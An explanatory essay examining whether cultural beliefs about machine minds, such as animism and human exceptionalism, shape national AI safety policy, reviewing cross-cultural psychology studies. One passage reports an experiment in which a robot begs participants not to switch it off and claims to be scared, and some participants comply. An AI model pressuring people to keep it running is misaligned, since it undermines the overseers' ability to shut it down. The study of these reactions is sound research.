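# Do cultural differences in views of non-human minds change national approaches to AI safety?

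## What the claim says and how it could be tested

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. Governments differ in the safety laws they write, the research they fund and the concerns they raise in international talks. One cultural explanation is that people in some parts of the world, especially East Asia, fear AI less because they find it natural that a machine might have a mind or a spirit, and that this affects how their governments handle its dangers.

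The popular version of the claim is about Japan. In *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (2018), Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, attributed Western wariness of robots to religion and the history of slavery. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, rocks, tools and houses have spirits and, according to Ito, humans have no special rank to defend. Bing Song, director of the Berggruen Institute's China Center, makes a similar case for China in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*. Song writes that traditions that do not place humans at the centre "probably" explain why the East has panicked less than the West about existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. The Straits Times reported in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that many Chinese see warnings of AI doom as "distinctly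 Western".

Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) make an academic version of this argument in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*. They contrast animism, the belief that non-human things, such as objects and places, have a spirit or inner life, with human exceptionalism, the belief that humans differ in kind from everything else and rank above it. In their account, people in cultures where animism persists can accept an intelligent machine as another inhabitant of the world, while people in cultures where human exceptionalism prevails find that it threatens both their jobs and their sense of being special. Yam and colleagues suggest that this apprehension may help explain why Western societies are slower to deploy new machines. They acknowledge that studies comparing East and West conflict, and that nobody had tested most of the mechanisms they propose.

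The claim uses a broad, borrowed definition of culture that includes institutions and policies as well as values and norms. But if policies are part of culture, "culture shapes policy" is true by definition and cannot be tested. Here, culture means the values, beliefs, norms and everyday practices that a group shares and passes on, but not laws or government programmes.

### The four steps

In its strongest form the claim is a chain of causes:

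1. Cultures differ in how much mind their members see in machines.
2. Those beliefs change how dangerous AI seems.
3. The sense of danger reaches law and research funding.
4. The resulting national differences make safety agreements between states easier or harder.

The claim fails if any step fails. Many people in a country might treat machines as if they had minds, but if its legislators are thinking only about export markets, that attitude won't affect its AI law. Even if every step holds, the effect of culture weakens with each one. In the simplest case, where each factor acts only through the next, the overall effect is the product of the effects at each step. If each of the three steps from culture to law had a standardised effect of 0.5, which psychologists would count as large, the product would be 0.125. A shift of one standard deviation in culture would then move the law by an eighth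 of a standard deviation, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that influences laws.

Seeing more mind in a machine could easily make it more frightening, since a machine that can plan could plan against people. The conclusion that East Asians worry less therefore requires culture to affect both how much mind people see in a machine and whether they regard another mind as a neighbour or a competitor. Song also mentions a different source of calm, which is that many Chinese philosophers doubt machines will ever exceed human intelligence. This is a forecast about technology that someone with no animist leanings could share.

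National policy may also shape cultural attitudes. Yam and colleagues concede that culture and national politics are not independent, and give Japan as an example. The Japanese government has long promoted social robots as an answer to an ageing and shrinking population, and that strategy has in turn influenced how the Japanese see themselves. A correlation between friendly attitudes and friendly policy would therefore not show which came first.

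### The robot that asks to stay on

Mind perception is the judgement that something has a mind. Psychologists usually measure it on two scales: agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act, and experience, the perceived capacity to feel, for example pain or pleasure. The scales come from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), in which visitors to a website compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered a single mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or a single personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more. Ratings of the 18 capacities fell along two dimensions, and God scored high on agency and low on experience. Respondents thought characters with more perceived agency would deserve more punishment for a wrong (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a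 perfect match), and said it would pain them more to harm characters with more perceived experience (0.85). The typical respondent was about 30, white, Christian and a Democrat, so researchers now compare cultures on scales that were developed in one of them.

Whether people credit a robot with experience or with agency may affect how willing they are to switch it off. For example, an old man's care robot might ask his daughter not to switch it off. If she thinks the robot is frightened, she is crediting it with experience, and she may feel cruel switching it off. But she may switch it off sooner if she credits it with agency, thinking it has worked out that it can't finish its job while it is off.

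Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, ran a similar experiment at a German university. Eighty-five people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of these people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object. Some referred to the robot's will, explaining that Nao had said it did not want to be switched off. Others felt sorry for it because it was afraid. An experimenter was controlling Nao from another room throughout, so the will and fear it expressed were not its own.

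Agency matters more for AI safety. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct it, which does not require the system to feel anything. Ordinary people seem to make a similar distinction. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) gave 2,702 participants in four experiments descriptions of an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Autonomy, which is similar to agency, raised perceived threat more than sentience did, while sentience raised moral concern more. A culture that inclines people to sense an inner life in things might therefore make them kinder to machines without much changing their fear of losing control.

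### Having a mind, being likeable, being trusted, being safe

Much writing on this subject confuses four judgements: that a machine has a mind, that one likes it, that one trusts it, and that it is safe. Anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human, adds to the confusion because it resembles mind perception but is distinct from it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to a chatbot and varied how human its manner was. People saw the warmer, chattier version as more humanlike, but not as significantly more conscious or intelligent.

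It also did not increase trust everywhere. The researchers measured trust with survey questions and a game played for real rewards, and found that a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. In the Nao experiment, people liked the robot better after a sociable conversation than after a businesslike one, but the sociable conversation made no significant difference to whether they switched it off. Views about safety are a separate matter, since someone can trust a chatbot with a tax return and still think that the technology as a whole may end badly. Japanese affection for Astro Boy, the cartoon robot who appears in nearly every account of this subject, is evidence of liking, but it is very weak evidence of how Japanese voters would regard a system that nobody could shut down.

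A single tradition can also lead to different judgements about different machines. Song finds that Confucians are the most alarmed of the Chinese philosophers, particularly by machines that enter family life and elder care. Yam and colleagues likewise expect that Asians who accept robots in general may refuse robot carers, because looking after one's parents is a filial duty.

### Four tests

If beliefs about machines drive policy, countries with similar beliefs should tend to have similar rules. On a first look, the evidence does not favour the claim. Gal (2019), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, found that policy in China, Japan and South Korea leaned towards treating AI as a tool, while society or popular culture in all three was exploring AI as a partner. Even if beliefs and policies did match, the link could be misleading because of confounders, which are factors that influence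 both the supposed cause and the outcome. For instance, a strong robot industry could make the public fond of robots and the government slow to restrict them. Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, also criticised psychologists for ignoring the statistical dependence of countries within a region. Japan, South Korea and China have influenced one another for centuries, so three similar results from them are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

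One test is whether a country's AI safety policy changes while its culture stays the same. A ministry can reverse its policy within a year, but religious traditions change over generations. Yam and colleagues cite research that links thinking styles in regions of China today to whether those regions historically farmed rice or wheat. A cause that changes this slowly cannot by itself explain a sudden change in policy. It could still explain where policy settles afterwards, so this test can show that culture is not enough to explain policy, but not that it is irrelevant.

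One test of the claim is whether people from different cultures disagree more than people from the same culture. In an earlier experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with the same chatbot for about four minutes and rate it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The countries fell into two groups, with averages of 3.98 and 3.29. That is a gap of 0.69 points, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' ratings spread around their group's average, was about 1.2 within each group. Group membership therefore accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in ratings. The researchers also drew the groups from the scores themselves, which tends to exaggerate the gap. Japan and South Korea fell into the same group as the United States and Germany, so the split was not between East and West. A defender of the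 cultural explanation can fairly reply that governments answer to majorities, and that a modest shift in the average can turn a minority into a majority.

If beliefs about machine minds shape national decisions, they should appear at least some of the time in the reasons officials give in explanatory notes, committee debates, funding calls and negotiating texts. Some of those stated reasons may be only rhetoric. A line about harmony between humans and machines is easy to add, so it is weak evidence of such beliefs. A binding provision that no economic or strategic interest explains would be much stronger evidence. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, interprets the language of risk as mostly strategy. In its reading, American talk of existential risk from "frontier models", the most capable AI systems of the day, presents American companies as both the danger and the indispensable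 partners in controlling it; European talk of ethics extends Europe's experience in regulating data; and China's phrase "global public good" resists a monopoly by a few nations. If that reading is right, national documents would differ just as the cultural explanation predicts, even though beliefs about machine minds played no part. The absence of such beliefs from documents is also ambiguous, since people seldom write down what everyone around them assumes.

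### Why a country average cannot show what moves a person

Much of the evidence on culture consists of national averages. According to *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural difference, researchers in the classic studies surveyed individuals in many nations, averaged the answers for each nation, and looked for patterns among the averages. The resulting scores do not represent individuals. Researchers also have to correct for differences between nations in wealth and in how people answer surveys.

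Country averages can be misleading about how individuals' views are related, as a made-up example shows. Three people in country A rate a machine's mind at 1, 2 and 3, and their fear of it at 5, 6 and 7. Three people in country B rate its mind at 4, 5 and 6, and their fear at 2, 3 and 4. In both countries, people who rate the machine's mind one point higher also rate their fear one point higher. But B has a higher average for mind than A (5 versus 2) and a lower average for fear (3 versus 6), so anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that seeing a mind in machines makes people less afraid. Something else about B, perhaps a booming economy, is keeping everyone's fear low there.

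Using country averages to infer relations among individuals risks what statisticians call the ecological fallacy, because the averages can obscure or even contradict those relations. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* includes this warning about its own data. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Across individuals, optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view, and it was among the leading predictors in every country. Yet the group of countries with the most favourable average, which they label religious-traditional, was not high in science optimism, so a comparison of country groups alone could have missed the strongest individual-level predictor.

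The two levels sometimes agree. *Cultural values*, a study of how people rate their own health, found similar associations with cultural values within countries and between them, though researchers could only know this by checking both. National averages can show that two countries differ. They are also a reasonable place to look for a link between public fear and law, since parliaments legislate for whole countries. But averages cannot show that the people who see a mind in a machine are the same people who fear it less, so researchers who want to test that have to ask each person both questions.

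## Where cultural differences over machine minds are said to come from

Yam and colleagues offer three explanations of why people in Asia might accept machines more readily than people in the West: each region's history, its religions, and its people's exposure to machines, on screen or in person.

In the historical account, early societies in both regions may well have believed that spirits animated the natural world. According to Yam and colleagues, Buddhism and Shinto continued to teach over the last 3,000 years that humans live alongside such spirits, while Western religion and philosophy increasingly set humans apart and belief in spirits declined. Because habits of thought can outlive the beliefs that produced them, this account implies that a Japanese atheist should be nearly as relaxed about robots as a Shinto priest, and that attitudes should change only over generations.

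According to the religious account, these differences come from what people believe and practise today, so a devout person should view machine minds differently from a non-believing neighbour. Yam and colleagues treat cultural and religious values as intertwined and discuss both under one heading, rather than separating religion from history.

The exposure account does not depend on belief in spirits. On this account, people who grew up with friendly robots on television, or who have met a real one and come to no harm, should be calmer about robots than people who have not, whatever their religion. A few years of exposure could be enough to change people's minds.

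### From spirits to robots

Yam and colleagues report that over 80 per cent of Japanese people take part in some practices of Shinto, which teaches that *kami*, or divinity, is present throughout nature. They see the same outlook in funerals for pets and in the KonMari tidying method, in which people greet their house and talk to their belongings as if they were conscious. A talking robot is less novel to people who already talk to objects.

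Song explains that Buddhism, by contrast, teaches the equality of all sentient beings, of which humans are only one kind. That equality covers a machine only if the machine can feel. But Big Think describes an idea in Mahayana, a main branch of Buddhism, that even non-sentient beings have Buddha nature, which would include machines whether or not they feel anything. Two Buddhists could therefore disagree about a robot and both have a basis in Buddhist teaching.

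Yam and colleagues begin their account of Western views with the "great chain of being", a medieval Christian ranking that runs from rocks through plants, animals, humans and angels up to God. Its secular successor is anthropocentrism, the belief that only humans have value in themselves and that everything else matters only as far as it is useful to them. They see two ways this belief leads to an aversion to machines. First, people favour members of their own group, and a sharp line around humanity leaves machines outside it. Second, if humans owe their rank to being the most intelligent creatures on Earth, a capable machine puts that rank in doubt.

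Each belief can lead to reactions other than the one this account assigns to it. Someone who thinks that humans differ in kind from everything else may conclude that no machine could be a real rival, and feel safe. This reassuring form of human exceptionalism appears in China. Zhou Guoping, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, took roughly this view at a forum in May 2026, calling AI a tool that runs on data and algorithms and could never replace real human value, as Zhou Mo (2026) reported in *Forum*.

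Animism can also be frightening, because spirits are not always friendly. An argument that animism makes people calm about machines must therefore also assume that the spirits mean well. In Japanese folklore, old tools can acquire spirits, and in one medieval tale discarded household objects come to life and take revenge on people.

Religious robots are perhaps the most striking evidence that Yam and colleagues offer. At a 400-year-old temple in Kyoto, a robot called Mindar delivers Buddhist sermons, whereas BlessU-2, a robot that read out blessings in a German Protestant church in 2017, had a minor role and has not spread. But a temple's decision to install a robot shows only that its priests are willing to try one, and doesn't show how worshippers respond. Yam and colleagues suspect that robot preachers may inspire less commitment than human ones, and cite "Exposure to robot preachers undermines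 religious commitment", an article by Jackson, who is one of the group.

### Astro Boy and Frankenstein

Popular writing often attributes the difference to stories, such as those of Astro Boy in Japan and Frankenstein's monster in the West. Yam and colleagues similarly contrast Astro Boy and Doraemon, a robotic cat that lives with a family and rescues their son from trouble, with the cyborg assassin in *The Terminator* (1984). They argue that people learn what to think of machines from stories, and that frightening stories affect them more than pleasant ones.

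The stories of Frankenstein and Astro Boy are more alike than the contrast suggests. In both, humans wrong the creature first, and the stories differ in how it responds. Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature, which turns violent only after people have rejected it. Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a dead son, then rejects him because he cannot grow, and sells him to a circus.

Both Western and Japanese fiction contain counterexamples. Western audiences have loved R2-D2, WALL-E and the Iron Giant, and in *Terminator 2* (1991) the same model of machine that was the assassin in the first film protects a boy. In a 1986 Doraemon film, *Nobita and the Steel Troops*, a robot army invades Earth to enslave humanity. *Power Rangers*, which Yam and colleagues list among Japan's positive depictions, is an American adaptation of a Japanese series, so children in both countries grew up with versions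 of the same heroes.

The average story may still differ between cultures. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how *Sayonara*, a 2015 Japanese film in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman, astonished American audiences, who found its robots more sensitive than its people. But establishing a difference in averages requires counting many stories, not just comparing two famous characters. Science fiction's effect on the people who build AI in the West is a separate question from its effect on the public.

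### Does meeting robots help?

Direct contact seems to make people more comfortable with robots in some of the studies that Yam and colleagues review. Nomura and colleagues found that Japanese students who had seen a real robot had less negative attitudes than students who had not, and Bartneck and colleagues found the same for people who had handled Aibo, a robot dog. But people who already like robots may be more likely to go and see them. Li and colleagues found that German participants liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did. Germans have plenty of experience with industrial robots, so exposure can explain the gap only if contact with industrial robots doesn't make people more comfortable with social ones.

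Other comparisons show little or no gap between East and West. MacDorman and colleagues found that Japanese and American participants both preferred humans to robots. In a test of automatic associations, both groups linked weapons more with robots than with humans. This link was only slightly stronger among the Americans, even though the Japanese participants had more exposure to robots. Haring and colleagues found similar levels of fear in Japanese and European participants. The Japanese had seen more robots in the media but had less personal contact with them, which casts doubt on the assumption that daily life in Japan is full of robots.

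Bartneck and colleagues suggest that experience may have taught Japanese participants what robots cannot do. This is plausible, since people are unlikely to like a robot that keeps failing. But if exposure can explain both positive and negative attitudes, the account is hard to refute unless researchers say in advance which kinds of exposure should lead to which attitudes.

### A robot-loving nation by design?

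Critics of the cultural explanation can argue that Japan's fondness for robots is partly a product of policy. Much of the material for this argument comes from Yam and colleagues, who describe how the government has long promoted social robots and how the mass media encouraged acceptance through stories of robots working alongside people. They also cite Kovacic (2018) on "the making of national robot history in Japan".

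The government drew on existing material. Astro Boy first appeared in 1952, when Japan's population was young and growing, and Shinto is far older. Officials, companies and journalists could choose which parts to use. They could put Astro Boy at the centre of a national story and leave out the steel troops, or present a new product as the latest expression of an old belief. A story made this way can be recent even if the belief behind it is real.

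If this is right, Shinto may explain why the public was receptive to a campaign for robots, but not why there was a campaign. This account would also explain why Japan's reputation is so much more distinctive than the attitudes that MacDorman and Haring measured. There is less evidence on how much the campaign changed people's minds. To find out, researchers would need to know what Japanese people thought of robots before it began.

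### Beyond East and West

A fourth account, from Ge and colleagues, starts from how people see themselves. In what psychologists call an independent model, a person is separate from others, and the environment is a passive background to act on. In an interdependent model, people are bound up with others and with their surroundings, which also act on them. Ge and colleagues expected people with an independent model to want control over AI and people with an interdependent model to want connection with it.

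Ge and colleagues asked European American, African American and Chinese respondents to imagine their ideal AI. Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it than European Americans did. They were also more open to an AI with autonomy, spontaneity and emotions. African Americans' answers shared features of both groups' answers. A simple religious account does not easily explain this last result. Most African Americans are Christians, so if Christian ideas about human rank were behind the wish for control, they should have answered much as European Americans did. Ge and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They also asked about ideals rather than regulation, and someone can want a spontaneous AI companion and still want a law against systems that nobody can switch off.

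Some of the clearest proposals to treat AI as a relative come from North America and the Pacific. Cree, Lakota and Hawaiian communities traditionally celebrate a connection with all living beings and things. Ge and colleagues report that Lewis and colleagues drew on these traditions when they proposed to "make kin" with AI. Relatives have duties to one another beyond acceptance, and a family may have to restrain one of its own members.

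Confucian thought offers a reason for calm that does not depend on spirits. Bertrand (2026), in *What's left for us after AI?*, explains that Confucians define a human being by *ren*, meaning both benevolence and humaneness, rather than by intelligence. A machine could then outthink everyone without taking away what makes people human. Humans still have a special status in this view, but on moral grounds. Song likewise describes the classical trinity of heaven, earth and man, in which humans are part of nature but have a unique ability to learn from it and help it flourish.

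Because Confucian ethics is about roles and relationships, its view of a machine depends largely on the role the machine is given. Song reports that some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AIs as companions or friends. But Song also notes that AI is not a "natural" development, and that many Chinese philosophers therefore want respect for natural ways of life to guide it and sometimes to suppress it. The belief in the unity of humans and nature can thus also support restricting AI. Song concedes that human-centred thinking is prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, which makes it risky to infer what Chinese people think today from classical texts.

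South and Southeast Asia, where about a third of humanity lives, barely feature in this research. Yam and colleagues cite one rare study, in which engineers in India reacted to robots much as people in Singapore did. That is too little evidence to show whether Hindu, Muslim or Buddhist ideas influenced these reactions.

### Zhao Tingyang and Liu Yongmou

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes the possibility of machine minds seriously. In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019), he argues that the danger of AI comes from self-consciousness, not capacity. In his view, a machine that could reflect on its own system could remake that system with new rules, and if it also invented a language as powerful as human language, it could do anything it wanted. He thinks such a machine would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and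 values, because he believes all hostility comes from these.

Zhao, a Chinese philosopher, draws partly on Chinese political thought to argue for tighter control of AI. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* lists several conditions that Zhao sets for safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, including energy so plentiful that humans and machines need not compete for it, and a kind of bomb that destroys any AI system that tries to modify its own programming. Zhao also wants a new world order based on *Tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese political idea. Zhou explains in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, that this order would use global authority to limit high-risk behaviour.

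In a talk at Tsinghua University in June 2025, Zhao criticised alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values or intentions. According to a translation quoted in a forum post by nfultz (2026), Zhao said that aligning AI with human nature and values carries a risk of "human species suicide". Zhao argued that humans are selfish, greedy and cruel, and that an AI that imitates them may become dangerous too, whereas current AI has no selfish genes. One weakness of this argument is that a system that pursues a goal with no regard for people could be deadly even if it had never learned to hate or envy anyone.

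Bertrand quotes Liu Yongmou, a philosopher of technology at Renmin University in Beijing, as saying that humanity's biggest problem is "the machinization of humans, not the humanization of machines". At a 2021 event that the Berggruen Institute describes in *Is Technology a "Smart" Drug?*, Liu argued that obsession with technology leaves people exhausted and passive without their noticing. Bertrand traces the concern to the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic in which an old gardener refuses a labour-saving device because people who use machines develop a "machine-heart", a mind that schemes and calculates.

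This is closer to Western thinking than Bertrand suggests when he presents it as almost the opposite. The book presented at that event, which Liu wrote with three other researchers, also draws on the European philosophers Martin Heidegger and Bernard Stiegler. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* makes a related Chinese argument that people are becoming "vassals" and "slaves" of an intelligent social system. Alienation is a central idea in Marx, whose work has been part of Chinese intellectual life for a century.

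Other Chinese thinkers take different positions. Bertrand mentions Zhu Songchun, the head of an AI research institute in Beijing, whose ambition to "set a heart for machines" seems close to what Zhao warns against. Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes replacing value alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition between humans and AI. The Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a 2020 collection by 17 thinkers, includes a chapter by Zhao on technological progress as a dangerous gamble and one by Zeng Yi on a harmonious society of humans and AI. These views vary so much that an official could find a Chinese philosophical justification for almost any AI policy.

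### Telling the accounts apart

If exposure matters most, attitudes should shift within years as machines spread. Yam and colleagues report that the number of robots per person grew by over 400 per cent in China between 2015 and 2020, and by less than 45 per cent in the United States. Chinese attitudes should have changed much more than American ones, at least among people who encounter the robots, but many robots work in factories that most of the public never enters. A better test would be to lend robots to randomly chosen households, and to question both them and similar households that received none before and after the loan.

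If religion matters most, attitudes should vary with belief within a country. Japanese Christians, for example, should be warier of intelligent machines than neighbours of the same age and education who hold animist beliefs. Shrine attendance would be a poor measure of those beliefs because most of the country takes part in some Shinto practice. Yam and colleagues also note that many people with animist beliefs do not consider themselves religious. Researchers would do better to ask people directly whether objects can have spirits.

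If believers and non-believers in Japan feel the same about machine minds but both differ from Americans, that would fit the historical account, in which old habits survive the loss of belief. It would also fit the argument that government and media built the attitude, because a national campaign reaches believers and non-believers alike. Timing could help separate the two explanations. An inherited habit should appear in surveys from before the campaign and fade slowly, while a promoted attitude should rise and fall with the promotion.

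One cause may also act through another. Yam and colleagues suspect that animist beliefs encouraged Japan's friendly robot stories, in which case religion would act partly through exposure to them, a pattern statisticians call mediation. A researcher who compared only people with equal exposure would then remove part of religion's effect and might wrongly conclude that religion did not matter.

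## How much mind people in different countries see in AI

In the ten-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States were all in the group that scored lower on how humanlike people found a chatbot. If animist traditions make machine minds easier to accept, people in Japan and South Korea should find a chatbot more humanlike than people in Germany and the United States do.

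### Ten countries and one chatbot

The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States and 100 in each of the other nine countries between August and October 2024. Participants chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a machine, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim a body or emotions. Nevertheless, 68 per cent rated it at least somewhat humanlike, and 90 per cent rated it at least somewhat intelligent, 78 per cent empathetic and 75 per cent conscious.

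The higher-scoring group consisted of Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil. Its average humanlikeness score was 3.98, against 3.29 in the other group. This gap is about 0.57 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. A randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would find the chatbot more humanlike than a randomly chosen person from the other group about two times in three.

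Grouping the countries by their scores exaggerates this gap but doesn't explain all of it. With 100 people per country, splitting ten countries with identical views into a top six and a bottom four would produce a gap of about 0.2 points by chance. The real gap is more than three times as large, so the two groups differ in how they answer. The rankings of individual countries are much less certain, because most of the averages have a margin of error of about a quarter of a point.

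The religious account does not predict this split. In five of the six higher-scoring countries most people are Christian or Muslim, while Japan is in the lower group despite its Shinto practice. Local animist traditions that survive in Indonesia, Nigeria or Mexico could explain the higher scores there, but that would leave unexplained why Japan's traditions have less effect.

The four lower-scoring countries are also the four richest, so the split could come from anything that goes with national wealth, including attitudes to new technology and the kind of person who joins an online survey panel. Age is a less likely explanation. Ratings rose with age until the late forties and then fell, so the young populations of Nigeria and Egypt should, if anything, have lowered their scores. Familiarity with AI does not seem to explain the split either, because people who had used AI a lot rated the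 chatbot much as others did.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also compared each country's score with its cultural distance from the United States, an index of how much two countries differ in their values and beliefs. People in more distant countries tended to find the chatbot more humanlike, but with only ten countries the correlation of 0.52 was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.87, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a very strong positive one. Researchers would need about 27 countries to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.52. Even a firm result would be hard to interpret, because the index measures how much a country differs from the United States but not how it differs, and Japan and Egypt could differ from it in different ways.

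China is missing. The researchers had planned a Chinese sample, but they could not use OpenAI's model there.

### What made the chatbot seem human

Participants also described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent how well it understood their point of view, 23 per cent its speed and 18 per cent its authenticity. Only 9 per cent mentioned intelligence, and fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness or a soul.

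These percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the two people who checked its work often disagreed. Even so, three-quarters of participants had rated the chatbot as conscious, yet almost nobody brought up consciousness unprompted. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that survey questions can themselves give people the idea. Some participants may also have thought the chatbot was conscious, but not felt that this was what made it seem human.

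There is some evidence that people use different cues to judge whether a chatbot is conscious than to judge whether it seems human. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), 123 South Koreans read a short explanation of subjective consciousness and then rated how conscious the chatbot seemed in 99 passages of its text. According to Comșa's review of research on perceived consciousness, *AI and Consciousness* (2026), passages scored higher when the chatbot reflected on itself or expressed emotion, and lower when it displayed knowledge. A chatbot that gives quick, knowledgeable answers about cooking could therefore seem quite human without seeming conscious.

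### Making it more human

In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil) to one of four versions of the chatbot. They varied its design and its manner separately. The humanlike design had a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and an uneven reply speed, while the machine-like one had a robot emoji and gave neutral, steady replies. The sociable manner was warm and included follow-up questions, while the other kept to facts.

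Combining the humanlike design with the sociable manner raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.39 points, more than half the gap between the two groups of countries in the first experiment. Ratings can therefore depend substantially on a chatbot's instructions and appearance, as well as on where its users live. The increase was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. An effect may still exist in those three countries, because the average increase was about a third of a standard deviation and each country's sample was only large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

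To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, which were worth money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times that number and decided how many to return. Participants knew the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points. Across all six countries, people sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one, but they wrote more messages to the most humanlike version, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations.

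Brazilians who used more humanlike versions were more eager to use the chatbot again, more likely to see it as a friend and more trusting of it. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but a factual manner lowered all three. This result counts against the expectation that Japanese people welcome humanlike machines. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that familiarity with such machines may have made Japanese users quicker to notice when one is inauthentic. A simpler possible explanation is that Japanese grammar marks levels of politeness, so a stranger who uses casual language and emojis without warmth may seem rude.

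The data may be too weak to support either explanation. The researchers made 108 country-level estimates (six outcomes for three humanlike versions in six countries), and about five of these would look significant by chance alone. They call these country comparisons exploratory.

### Two ways of seeing a mind in a robot

*Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) reports a study that asked the same people about their belief in spirits and about the mind of a robot. The researchers measured animism with statements such as one about a spirit living in the sea. They then showed participants pictures of iCub, a humanoid robot, in everyday scenes. They measured how far participants explained its behaviour by mental states, for example by agreeing that iCub "is interested in these objects" and not just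 scanning them, and how close they placed it to the human figure on a line between a robot and a human. Participants also rated how far the robot had a spirit or was conscious.

The first experiment had 270 participants from 27 countries. Those with stronger animist beliefs placed the robot closer to humans, were more inclined to think it had a spirit, and attributed more emotion and thought to robots. Animism was linked to attributing intentions only indirectly, because people who placed the robot closer to humans also saw more intention in it. Of these measures, intention is the closest to agency and so the most relevant to loss of control.

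This supports part of the cultural explanation, since animist beliefs do go with seeing more mind in robots. The second experiment offers less support. Among 153 people from Japan and South Korea and 160 from Germany and the United States, the East Asians were more animist, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Region accounted for little more than 1 per cent of the variation in animist belief. If that is typical, the cultural explanation relies on a very small difference in belief between regions.

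The regions differed more in which views of the robot were associated with animism. Among Westerners, the statistical model explained 12.9 per cent of the variation in how close to humans they placed the robot, but only 3.5 per cent of the variation in how readily they explained its behaviour by mental states. Among East Asians, the figures were 0.2 and 11.9 per cent. Spatola and colleagues conclude that Westerners think of a spirit as something human, so a Westerner who sees a spirit in a robot sees the robot as more like a person. An East Asian who believes in spirits can credit a robot with mental states without thinking it humanlike.

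The evidence is stronger for the first half of this contrast than for the second. If animism were the only predictor in the model, its correlation with placing the robot close to humans would be about 0.36 among Westerners and 0.04 among East Asians, a difference too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size. Its correlation with explaining behaviour by mental states would be 0.19 among Westerners and 0.34 among East Asians, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

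The finding gives defenders of the cultural explanation their best answer to the ten-country result. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues based their two groups of countries on the word "humanlike". If Japanese people can see a mind without seeing anything human, a low score for humanlikeness is weak evidence of how much mind they see. If this answer is right, Japan and South Korea should score higher on "conscious", relative to other countries, than they do on "humanlike". Anyone can check this in the public data from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who asked about both.

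### Other surveys

*Cross-cultural perceptions of AI*, the abstract of a research talk, describes a survey of 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who saw more agency or more experience in AI were more likely to regard it as conscious. Experience mattered more in judgments about whether AI is conscious now, and agency in judgments about whether it will be. The countries differed in their views of today's AI, but less so in their views of future AI.

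That narrowing counts against the idea that cultures disagree about whether a machine could ever have a mind. Such a disagreement should be at least as visible in forecasts, where people have no actual product to judge. It suggests that people in these countries disagree more about what current AI is like than about what is possible. But the survey included no East Asian country, so it cannot test the idea in the region its supporters cite most often.

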